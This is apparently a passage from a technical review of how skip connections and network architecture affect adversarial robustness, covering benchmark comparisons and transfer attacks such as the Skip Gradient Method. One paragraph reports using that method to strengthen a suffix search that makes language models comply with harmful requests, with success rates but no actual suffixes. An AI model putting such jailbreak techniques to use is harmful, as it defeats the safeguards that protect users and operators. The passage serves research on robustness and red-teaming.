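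Divergence between long generated texts is weak evidence that a network amplifies perturbations within a single pass. The clearest difference is that a long text takes many passes to generate. Choosing the most likely token at each pass turns a continuous change in scores into an all-or-nothing change in the text. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny perturbation can change which one is chosen, even in a network that attenuates it. If a perturbation changes one token in 500 on average, the chance that 1,000 tokens all stay the same is only 14%.

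So the results are compatible, and a model can have plateaus within each pass and still produce diverging texts. It is less clear how the growth in the first layers relates to the plateaus, because none of these experiments follows one perturbation in one model from the linear range to the edge of a plateau.

### Removing parallel streams

In a model with hyper-connections, a perturbation can travel along several residual streams, and one stream might compensate for damage to another. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested this in a language model with 781 million parameters and four streams, using the constrained mixing of mHC. They set two streams to zero at one layer and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They then restored one of the two and measured how much this reduced the change. They kept the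 mixing matrices fixed throughout.

| Streams set to zero | Damage undone by restoring the first | Damage undone by restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Peng and colleagues describe streams 0 and 2 as redundant because either can undo most of the damage. Stream 1 contributes least in every pairing, although its activations are similar to those of stream 3. Streams with similar activations are therefore not necessarily interchangeable.

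The percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's output scores. If two streams each push the scores equally far in the same direction, removing both causes four times the divergence of removing one. Restoring either stream then eliminates 75% of the divergence, even though neither was a backup for the other. If the two effects are at right angles, restoring one stream eliminates 50%. Removing a whole stream is a large change, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but most of the measured values lie in or near the range of 50% to 75%.

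The experiment also does not test input perturbations, which can reach all four streams at once.

### Random directions and adversaries

The image studies used attacks that an adversary could carry out by changing pixels. The language-model studies mostly changed internal activations or embeddings, either at random or along directions the researchers chose. An attacker who controls only the prompt cannot set these values freely, because each token has a fixed embedding. Some of the perturbed activations may not correspond to any prompt.

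Random tests can also miss the directions that matter most to an attacker. On average, a random direction in Llama's residual stream has only about 4% of its length within any given set of seven dimensions, so a perturbation lying entirely within the seven dominant directions would have about 24 times as much of its length there. In ResNet-110, random noise shrank in the same stage where an FGSM perturbation of the same initial length grew sharply.

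MELBO comes closest to an attack because it searches for the directions that most affect later layers, but it searches over activations without looking for a prompt that would produce them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the change in the model's predictions and found that sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. A plateau that is wide along typical directions might therefore be much narrower along a direction that an optimized prompt could reach.

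## Controlled comparisons of architectures under attack

Measurements inside a trained network show where a perturbation grows, but not which architecture classifies the most images correctly under attack. To compare this robust accuracy, researchers train several architectures in the same way and attack them within the same size limit. *RobustART* (2021), an ImageNet benchmark, does this and also runs tests that vary the training while keeping the architecture fixed.

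Size is hard to hold fixed because changing a network's connections usually changes the number of parameters or the amount of computation. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued in *RobArch* that studies of architecture rarely limit capacity, which leaves it unclear where the robustness comes from.

### Normally trained networks

Without adversarial training, nearly every architecture fails under a strong attack. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained an eight-layer VGG on photographs of house numbers. It classified 94.5% of clean images correctly but 1.6% of images attacked with PGD under an L2 limit. Networks that all score close to zero can't be ranked, so comparisons of normally trained networks tend to use weaker attacks, and the ranking then depends on which attack is used.

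The table shows some of their results for ready-made ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | Batch normalization | Clean | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no | 79.1% | 41.4% | 39.1% |
| VGG-16 | no | 90.4% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| VGG-16 | yes | 91.5% | 65.4% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 88.7% | 79.6% | 31.1% |
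| DenseNet-121 | yes | 92.0% | 79.9% | 34.8% |

AlexNet performs worst of the five networks under random noise and best under PGD. The two networks with skip connections perform far better than the others under noise but rank in the middle under PGD.

### Batch normalization as a confounder

The table also shows that the apparent effect of skip connections depends on which VGG-16 is used for comparison. ResNet-18 looks much more robust to PGD than the VGG-16 with batch normalization (31.1% against 22.0%), but slightly less robust than the VGG-16 without it. The original VGG had no batch normalization and ResNet always did, so comparing the two standard designs changes both the skip connections and the normalization.

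Galloway and colleagues isolated the effect of normalization by training the same networks with and without it. On CIFAR-10, batch normalization raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer VGG from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. For a WideResNet, a ResNet with many more channels per layer, accuracy under PGD was 14.9% with batch normalization and 20.3% with an initialization method that reduces the need for it.

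The effects of depth are also hard to separate from those of normalization. The deepest VGG they could train without batch normalization had 13 layers, and one of its ten runs failed, so a comparison that includes a deeper plain network will usually include batch normalization too. They also dispute the link that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured between vulnerability and the number of inputs, because it disappeared when they replaced batch normalization with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

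Their attack was mild, and they say the tests are not a formal security evaluation. The limit of 0.03 seems to apply to images already rescaled to unit variance. For CIFAR-10, that would be nearer 2/255 on the original pixel scale, compared with the usual 8/255 (about 0.03). The smaller limit would help explain how a normally trained network could keep half its accuracy.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) agrees that batch normalization harms robustness but attributes the harm to one part of it, the reuse of training averages at test time. This reuse assumes that test images come from the same distribution as training images, and an attack breaks that assumption.

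The second reply is that the harm does not appear under adversarial training. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Shihua Huang, Zhichao Lu and colleagues adversarially trained the same residual network with different normalization layers. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 51.4% with batch normalization and 49.3% with instance normalization, which rescales each channel of each image separately. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 16.3% and 8.2%. Group normalization, which rescales groups of channels, did slightly better than batch normalization against PGD on CIFAR-10 but worse overall. All of these networks used some form of normalization, so the result does not contradict Galloway and colleagues, but it does suggest that their finding is a poor guide to choosing a layer for adversarial training.

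### A grid of 125 networks

Adversarial training lifts robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to around 50%, so differences between architectures can be measured. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Hanxun Huang, Yisen Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the most systematic early comparison. It starts from WideResNet-34-10, a common choice in research on defences, which has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. The network's residual blocks form three stages of five blocks each. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the activations and doubles the number of channels.

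Each of the three stages could have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, giving 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 networks. Every network was trained on CIFAR-10 against a 10-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, then tested against a 20-step PGD attack with the same limit. The table shows the five most robust networks and the standard one, which ranked 45th.

| Blocks per stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
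|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.2 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 25.9 million | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 39.7 million | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 21.3 million | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 17.6 million | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (standard) | 46.2 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |

All five networks have a short last stage. When the researchers varied one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. The number of parameters was a poor predictor of robust accuracy. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million.

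The networks differ in size mostly because of the number of blocks in the last stage. Differences between rows of the table show that each block adds about 0.5 million parameters in the first stage, 1.8 million in the second and 7.4 million in the third. But a block needs roughly the same amount of computation in every stage, because later blocks have more channels but fewer positions to process. The 9-7-1 network therefore has half the parameters of the standard one but needs slightly more computation, because it has two more blocks. The 7-5-1 network has two fewer blocks than the standard one and is still 1.5 points more robust, so extra computation cannot fully explain the gain in robustness.

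Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. A network with all 15 blocks but only 40% of the standard number of channels in the last stage reached 54.28% with 17 million parameters. Doing both did not help further, and removing the last stage entirely lowered the score by about 2 points.

Small gaps in these tables mean little. The standard network's score differed by 0.61 points between the depth experiment (51.43%) and the width experiment (52.04%), which is more than the 0.4-point gap between the two best networks. The 2.6-point gap between the best network and the standard one is harder to explain by chance, though picking the best of 125 results on the test images will have inflated the top score somewhat.

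### Why the last stage matters

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between capacity and the Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training needs capacity, because the network has to fit perturbed images as well as clean ones. But extra capacity can also make the output more sensitive. They prove that if the weights of layer j are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σⱼ, and hⱼ is the number of units in that layer, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product over all layers of

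(√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) σⱼ.

The bound grows with width if σⱼ stays the same. But under He initialization, σⱼ shrinks as layers widen, and for layers of equal width the factor is 2.83 at any width, so the claim about width depends on how large the weights are after training. The formula is also the same for every layer, so it does not justify shrinking the last stage rather than the first.

For each test image, the researchers divided the change in a layer's output under attack by the size of the input perturbation, then averaged the results. Narrowing the first stage reduced this ratio within that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second reduced both, but robust accuracy did not improve, presumably because the network lost capacity it needed. Only narrowing the last stage both lowered the ratio for the whole network and raised robust accuracy. They conjecture that the last stage matters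 more because no later block can undo its amplification. The late jump that Rothauge and colleagues saw in an attack on ResNet-110 is consistent with this conjecture. Like other measures of gain, the ratio depends on the scale of the outputs.

A second series of networks helps separate the two sides of the trade-off. All have the narrow last stage, but the researchers scaled the width of the whole network up or down. The last column divides accuracy under PGD by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

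| Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.25 | 1.1 million | 80.61% | 50.90% | 63% |
| × 0.5 | 4.3 million | 84.31% | 54.07% | 64% |
| × 1 | 17.1 million | 87.00% | 54.99% | 63% |
| × 1.5 | 38.3 million | 87.68% | 55.33% | 63% |
| × 2 | 68.1 million | 88.12% | 55.35% | 63% |

A 64-fold increase in parameters hardly changes the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. Wider networks have higher robust accuracy here because they classify more images correctly to begin with. For the standard WideResNet-34-10, 60% of correct predictions survive. By contrast, narrowing the last stage doesn't change clean accuracy but makes the predictions harder to alter.

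The advantage is smaller under stronger attacks. The widest network in the table, WRN-34-R, beat a standard WideResNet with about as many parameters by 2.3 points under PGD but only 0.85 under AutoAttack (50.03% against 49.18%). WRN-34-R also needs twice as much computation, according to figures from Shihua Huang and colleagues, because it moves parameters from the last stage to earlier stages, which process more positions. At equal computation, the advantage might be smaller still.

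With the same recipe, DenseNet-121 (7 million parameters) reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard WideResNet (66 million) 49.18%, and the plain VGG-11 (9 million) 39.84%. Without adversarial training, however, Galloway and colleagues found a small VGG far more robust than a WideResNet. The ranking of normally trained networks is thus a poor predictor of their ranking after adversarial training. The VGG-11 result also does not isolate the effect of skip connections, because VGG-11 is much shallower than the other two networks and less accurate on clean images.

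### Block design, depth and width

Shihua Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks. Most of their experiments used TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. They first changed the residual block while keeping the network's parameter count (262 to 270 million) and computation almost constant. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

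| Residual branch | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: two 3×3 convolutions | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck: a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| 3×3 convolution split into parallel groups | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| Links from each group to the next | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| Channel reweighting with its own skip connection | 60.48% | 57.78% |

The largest gain comes from the links between groups, which create paths of several lengths inside a single branch. Because the links hardly change the model's size, this is some of the best evidence that extra paths can help under attack. More paths do not always help, however. Splitting the convolution into parallel groups hardly improved accuracy under PGD in the bottleneck block and lowered robust accuracy in the basic block.

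Applying the activation function before each convolution was generally better than applying it afterwards, especially in the basic block. Smooth activation functions, which earlier studies had recommended, outperformed ReLU only with a longer and more elaborate training recipe.

The researchers then trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy, but their distribution across the stages mattered. The best networks had block ratios of about 2:2:1 and width ratios of about 2:2.5:1, which agrees with the earlier finding about the last stage.

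At a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones until the number of blocks reached about 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors. Robust accuracy peaked there and fell quickly beyond it. In WideResNet-28-10, which has 12 blocks and width factors that sum to 30, the share is 29%. The 70% figure is not universal, because it depends on the units for width. The advantage of depth is still notable, because product bounds grow exponentially with depth and would suggest preferring shallow networks.

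Combining the new block with the new proportions produced a family called RobustResNet. Its smallest member uses the same computation as WideResNet-28-10 and about half the parameters, and it reached 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.66% for WideResNet-28-10. Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added only 1.1 points and required more than seven times the computation.

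### Automated searches

Another way to study wiring is to sample it at random. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, built networks from repeated cells. Each cell has 14 possible connections, and each connection can carry a convolution, an unchanged copy, both or neither. Adversarially training thousands of such networks separately would cost too much. They did the following instead:

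1. They trained one large network that contains every possible connection, switching off a random selection for each batch of images.
2. They sampled 1,000 smaller networks from it, each of which inherited its weights.
3. They adversarially trained each sample for three more epochs (passes through the training data) and measured its accuracy under PGD.

The average was 50.3%, with some samples far below it. A linear classifier separated the 300 most robust networks from the 300 least robust by their connections alone, with 98.7% accuracy on the networks it was trained on. Almost all its weights were positive, so nearly any added connection made a network more likely to be in the robust group. Guo and colleagues concluded that dense connections improve robustness.

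A denser cell usually has more convolutions, and therefore more parameters, so capacity could account for much of the apparent benefit of density. Robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions, and networks grouped by that number had clearly different accuracies. Convolutions between neighbouring points in the cell helped more than those that skipped ahead.

In their own tests, RobNets, the networks they designed from these findings, did about 5 points better than widely used architectures. The advantage did not hold up when Shihua Huang and colleagues used the same recipe to train several architectures found by automated search, at nearly equal computation.

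| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 47.48% |
| RACL (searched) | 32.5 million | 51.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% |
| AdvRush (searched) | 32.6 million | 52.90% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 54.42% |

RobNet came last, 4 points behind the ordinary WideResNet. The winning network's designers ran this retest, but they had no obvious reason to favour WideResNet over RobNet.

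### Removing or weakening skip connections

The most direct test of a skip connection is to retrain the network without it. Dinh, Bertozzi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Sparsity Meets Robustness* with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training with perturbations limited to 8/255. They repeated the test with a pair of ResNet-20s that add random noise in each block and average their outputs.

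| Network | Clean | FGSM | 20-step attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 76.07% | 51.24% | 47.25% | 59.30% |
| Without skip connections | 75.45% | 51.03% | 47.22% | 58.44% |
| Noisy pair | 80.34% | 57.11% | 50.02% | 66.77% |
| Without skip connections | 79.12% | 55.76% | 49.92% | 66.26% |

Under the strongest attack in the table, removing the skip connections lowers accuracy by only 0.03 and 0.10 points, which does not support Dinh and colleagues' claim that removing them hurts performance significantly. Clean accuracy falls by more, so the skip connections seem to help slightly with learning the task and hardly at all with resisting the attack.

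A plain twenty-layer network with batch normalization is shallow enough to train well. In much deeper networks, removing the skip connections would probably reduce robust accuracy far more, but for a different reason. Kumano and colleagues found that deep plain networks can fail to train adversarially at all, and a network that never learned the task has low robust accuracy regardless of how its layers affect perturbations.

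A skip connection around a smaller module, squeeze-and-excitation, made a clearer difference. This module computes a weight for each channel from the whole image and multiplies the channel by it. It usually improves normally trained networks, but Shihua Huang and colleagues found that under adversarial training it lowered accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack from 55.07% to 54.52%. Adding a skip connection around the module raised accuracy to 55.95% without adding parameters. They suggest that the module on its own suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly, and that the skip connection limits this.

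They also describe the claim that residual connections improve robustness as well founded, citing *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey, 2020). That paper does show a benefit, but in unusual networks that compute their activations by repeatedly solving an optimization problem. In those networks, skip connections let information spread through the layers in fewer rounds. An ordinary network runs each layer only once, so it cannot benefit in this way.

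Researchers can also keep the skip connection and weaken the branch. *Towards Robust ResNet* (Jingfeng Zhang, Bo Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces x + g(x) with x + hg(x) and sets h to 0.1. If noise of size ε in the input changes each branch's output by at most W, then after D blocks the noise is at most ε + hDW. Reducing h from 1 to 0.1 therefore cuts the maximum added noise to a tenth, provided that training does not make the branches more sensitive to compensate. In a 218-layer ResNet, the smaller h led to much smaller weights in an early layer, but this is weak evidence about sensitivity because batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights before it. The paper also reports that a small h makes networks more robust to noisy inputs, though noise is a much easier test than an attack, as the ImageNet table above shows.

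*On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) studies attacks that use a trained model to reconstruct private images from its training data. Weakening the skip connections in the last stage of DenseNet-201 lowered the success of these attacks by about 12 points and the model's accuracy by about 1 point. Because this result concerns privacy, the same change may do nothing against adversarial perturbations.

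### Architecture compared with training and data

Shihua Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of architecture with other ways of improving robustness. Both networks in the table use about the same amount of computation, and the figures come from testing them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Training | WideResNet-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.8 points |
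| Advanced, with data augmentation | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.9 points |
| Advanced, with 500,000 extra images | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.9 points |

Better training added nearly 6 points to the WideResNet, and extra images added another 5. The new architecture added between 1 and 3 points, and its benefit shrank as training improved. The two higher WideResNet figures come from other groups' papers, so the training recipes in those rows do not match exactly.

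When to stop training can matter as much as the architecture. Hanxun Huang and colleagues tested a standard WideResNet, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.18% at its best point in training but only 46.06% at the end. This 3-point drop is larger than the gain from their redesign.

Architecture may matter more on larger images. *Robust Principles* (2023) applied three design rules to several networks and reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet. For example, ResNet-101 rose from 39.78% to 46.26% on ImageNet, while a WideResNet-70-16 rose from 65.02% to 66.33% on CIFAR-10.

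### The current leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks adversarially trained image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyzed all 186 of its models in July 2026. The leaders were:

| Dataset and limit per pixel value | Leading network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
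| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a trained network's activations. Swin-L is a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. The ImageNet figure is much higher than the CIFAR-100 figure partly because the perturbation limit on ImageNet is smaller.

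WideResNets have led on CIFAR-10 for years, and their scores have risen from about 53% for an early WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES to 75%. The basic design changed little, so most of the improvement must come from training, data and size. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. WideResNets are still a standard test bed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, adds a module to WideResNet-34-10 and reports higher AutoAttack accuracy under three training methods, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

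The leaderboard rankings don't show whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, because the entries differ in size, training method and sometimes data. A transformer leads on ImageNet, while convolutional networks lead on the CIFAR datasets. A fair comparison would train both kinds of network with the same data, recipe and amount of computation, with enough tuning for each, since a recipe developed for WideResNets may not suit a transformer.

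## Attacks that make use of the skip path

An attacker often cannot compute gradients for the network they want to fool, because its owner keeps the weights secret. In a transfer attack, they craft adversarial images on a surrogate, a network whose weights they have, and submit those images to the target. This is much less reliable than attacking the target directly. When Wu and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-152, the images fooled ResNet-152 99.9% of the time but Inception V3 only 26.6%. They found that an attacker can narrow this gap with little extra computation if the surrogate has skip connections.

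### The Skip Gradient Method

In a surrogate with L residual blocks whose branches have Jacobians J₁ to J_L, the gradient of the loss at the input is the gradient at the last block's output multiplied by

(I + J_L) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁).

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies every branch derivative by a factor γ below 1:

(I + γJ_L) … (I + γJ₂)(I + γJ₁).

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies the gradient contribution of each route through k residual branches by γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, a route through one branch keeps half its contribution and a route through ten keeps about a thousandth. If each of 50 branches multiplied the gradient by 0.2, the routes, weighted by contribution, would pass through an average of 8.3 branches without SGM and 4.5 with it.

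The forward pass stays the same, so the surrogate's predictions and loss do not change. The modified gradient is no longer the true gradient of that loss, so the attacker deliberately follows a direction that is not the steepest one on the surrogate. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking the whole gradient has no effect, and only the relative weight of the skip and residual routes matters.

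Wu and colleagues got the idea for the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) from an experiment on ResNet-18. When they backpropagated through the skip connections of the last two residual blocks instead of the residual branches, the attack's success rate against VGG19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. They then tested SGM with γ = 0.5 on eight surrogate models, using 5,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and Inception V3 as the target.

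| Surrogate | Residual blocks or dense layers | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

The standard deviation over five runs was below one point in every case, so the gains are not due to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections, but the table only partly supports this. ResNet-34 has a third as many residual blocks as ResNet-152 but does almost as well, and it does better than ResNet-50, which has the same number of blocks as ResNet-34. Without SGM, going from 8 blocks to 50 adds only about 3 points.

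The best γ was about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. This value depended much more on the surrogate than on the target, so an attacker can tune γ against a second network of their own. With γ = 0.2, the success rate of attacks from ResNet-152 against Inception V3 rose further, to 57.2%.

### Transformers, Inception and language models

*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Yisen Wang, Yichuan Mo and colleagues, 2024) extended SGM to other architectures. The gradient of a transformer block has four terms, because the attention and feed-forward layers each have a skip connection, and SGM weights them by 1, γ, γ and γ². With the vision transformer ViT-B as surrogate and γ = 0.6, SGM raised the attack's success rate from 16.3% to 21.0% against VGG16, and from 26.0% to 32.6% against TNT-S, another transformer. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, the gain against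 VGG16 was larger, from 45.0% to 58.7%.

They also applied SGM to Inception V3, which has no skip connections. Its modules have parallel branches with one, two or three convolutions in a row, and the researchers multiplied the gradient by γ at every convolution. In a module with four branches, the weights are γ, γ, γ² and γ³. Dividing all four by γ doesn't change the signs of the gradient, so the relative weights for γ = 0.6 are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.36. The success rate rose from 29.7% to 45.4% against VGG16 and from 29.6% to 44.9% against Inception V4. The method therefore doesn't require skip connections, but it does need routes of different lengths.

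To attack language models, the researchers combined SGM with an existing method that searches for a suffix to make a model comply with a harmful request. They optimized the suffixes on Vicuna-7B and tested them on four other models. When one suffix had to work for many prompts, SGM raised the average success rate on all four models, for example from 50.5% to 70.0% on Pythia-12B and from 2% to 6% on Vicuna-13B. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the models date from 2023.

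### Randomly perturbed skip connections

SGM weakens the branches by a fixed amount. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) instead scales each skip connection by a random factor. Each block computes λx + g(x), with λ drawn from a uniform distribution centred on 1. For ResNet-50 the range was 0.78 to 1.22, which lowered the network's accuracy by about 10%. Each random draw gives a slightly different network, a "ghost", without any training. Unlike SGM, the random scaling also changes the forward pass.

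The table gives the average success of an iterative FGSM attack against networks other than the surrogate, ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network attacked | Success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| The original ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 1 |
| One ghost, used for every step | 8.4% | 1 |
| Ten ghosts, one for each step | 23.4% | 1 |
| The same ten ghosts at every step | 28.8% | 10 |
| Ten new ghosts at every step | 35.9% | 10 |

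The benefit comes from using many different ghosts. A single ghost is a worse surrogate than the original network, so randomly perturbing the skip connections does not in itself improve the gradient. In another test, which also counted success on the surrogate itself, thirty ghosts of one ResNet-50 reached a success rate of 38.3%, compared with 33.6% for three separately trained ResNet-50s using the same amount of computation. For networks without skip connections, Li and colleagues made ghosts with dropout, which switches off random activations. Ten such ghosts of Inception V3 raised success only from 5.3% to 6.3%, and a hundred raised it to 12.3%.

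### Compared with newer attacks

SGM is now well behind the strongest transfer attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Xiaosen Wang, Zhijin Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives each attack's average success rate over 13 models, including the surrogate ResNet-50 and five defences.

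| Attack | Main idea | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Add momentum to iterative FGSM | 38.3% |
| Ghost Networks | Randomly perturb the surrogate | 43.9% |
| SGM | Weaken the branches in the backward pass | 46.5% |
| LinBP | Ignore ReLU in the backward pass | 46.6% |
| BPA | Use smoother derivatives for ReLU and max pooling | 66.5% |
| AWT | Adjust the surrogate's weights during the attack | 74.4% |
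| DRA | Retrain the surrogate to align its gradients with the data distribution | 86.4% |
| OPS | Combine many image transformations and random perturbations | 91.2% |

Ghost Networks' score in the benchmark probably comes from using ResNet-50 alone as the surrogate, although the benchmark lists it among attacks on four surrogates at once. Ghost Networks fooled VGG-16, one of those four, only 77% of the time, while most of the other attacks in that group did so at least 95% of the time.

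SGM can still strengthen other attacks. When Yisen Wang and colleagues added it to SIA, which transforms different blocks of the image in different ways, the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception V4 rose from 42.4% to 53.1%. They tried 35 attacks but not AWT, DRA or OPS, which leave less room for improvement. Adversarially trained targets are much harder to fool. Adding SGM to PGD raised the success rate from 21.3% to 22.4% against one such network and from 8.8% to 11.0% against another.

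### Are targets with skip connections easier to fool?

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker exploits the skip connections of the surrogate, which the attacker can choose freely. If the owner of a target removed its skip connections, the attacker could still use a DenseNet as the surrogate. Wu and colleagues call their finding a security weakness of skip connections, but testing whether skip connections make a target vulnerable requires holding the surrogate fixed and comparing targets. The table makes this comparison using other results from Wu and colleagues, who used γ = 0.2 for ResNet-152 and 0.5 for DenseNet-201.

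| Target | Skip connections | ResNet-152, PGD | ResNet-152, SGM | DenseNet-201, PGD | DenseNet-201, SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | no | 45.0% | 79.9% | 57.6% | 82.7% |
| SENet-154 | yes | 29.4% | 61.8% | 39.8% | 72.0% |
| Inception V3 | no | 26.6% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 65.5% |
| Inception V4 | no | 21.0% | 48.6% | 31.8% | 58.8% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | yes | 19.1% | 45.4% | 25.9% | 55.0% |

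The attacks worked best on VGG19, which has no skip connections, and worst on Inception-ResNet V2, which has them. The most informative comparison is between Inception V4 and Inception-ResNet V2, because their designs are closely related. The version with skip connections was harder to fool in all four columns, by 2 to 6 points.

The networks differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that skip connections protect a target. Wu and colleagues also chose images that all the surrogates classified correctly, without requiring the same of the targets, so VGG19 may have misclassified some of them even without the attack. But the results do not suggest that a target with skip connections is easier to fool. Neither does Dinh and colleagues' test with retrained ResNet-20s, in which removing the skip connections hardly changed robust accuracy under the strongest attack.

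### Why the modified gradient transfers

Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections expose low-level information, which different networks have in common. Yisen Wang and colleagues add that a smaller γ spreads the perturbation over more of the image. They illustrate this with four images for which the target's confidence in the correct class fell as γ decreased from 1 to 0.5. The drop is consistent with the explanation but does not test it, because any change that improved transfer would lower that confidence.

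Another possibility is that the modified gradient gives a better direction for large steps. A route through fewer branches passes through fewer ReLU units that can switch on or off, so its contribution to the gradient may change less as the image changes. Wu and colleagues found evidence that supports this explanation. SGM also made single-step FGSM attacks on the surrogate itself more successful, even though those attacks don't need to transfer. It did not help when perturbations were smaller than 2/255, where the true gradient is almost exactly the best direction.

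LinBP supports the same idea, because it makes the backward pass more linear without favouring skip connections and does as well as SGM in the 2026 benchmark. However, *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), which introduced LinBP, found that adding SGM improved it further, so the two methods do not have exactly the same effect.

Variety among surrogates explains why Ghost Networks works better than it explains why SGM works. Ghost Networks scales skip connections by random factors centred on 1, which does not systematically favour short routes, and a single ghost network does badly on its own. SGM improves transfer with a single network and the same γ at every step.

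Similarity between surrogate and target also affects transfer. Attacks made on shallow surrogates transferred better to VGG19, and those made on deep surrogates transferred better to deeper targets. But similarity cannot be the main reason for SGM's gains, which appear even for pairs as different as ViT-B and VGG16.

Yisen Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, that attacks transfer well when they push an image away from the distribution of the training data. They prove that some γ below 1 gives a direction at least as well aligned with that push as the ordinary gradient is. The proof covers a model with two inputs and a single residual block, and requires limits on the branch's derivatives. DRA trains for this alignment directly, so its high score is stronger evidence that the alignment matters, but it is little evidence about skip connections.

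The evidence best fits the explanation based on short, more nearly linear routes, since SGM also works on Inception V3. Shared low-level features may still contribute, because the same routes could carry them. A more direct test would be to train the same surrogate with and without skip connections and compare how well ordinary PGD attacks transfer from each.

### Reconstructing training data

In a model inversion attack on a face classifier, the attacker tries to recover what the people in the classifier's training data look like. The attacker uses a generator, a network that produces realistic faces, and adjusts its input by gradient descent until the classifier assigns the generated face to the chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face resembles that person, and the attack accuracy is the share of faces that pass.

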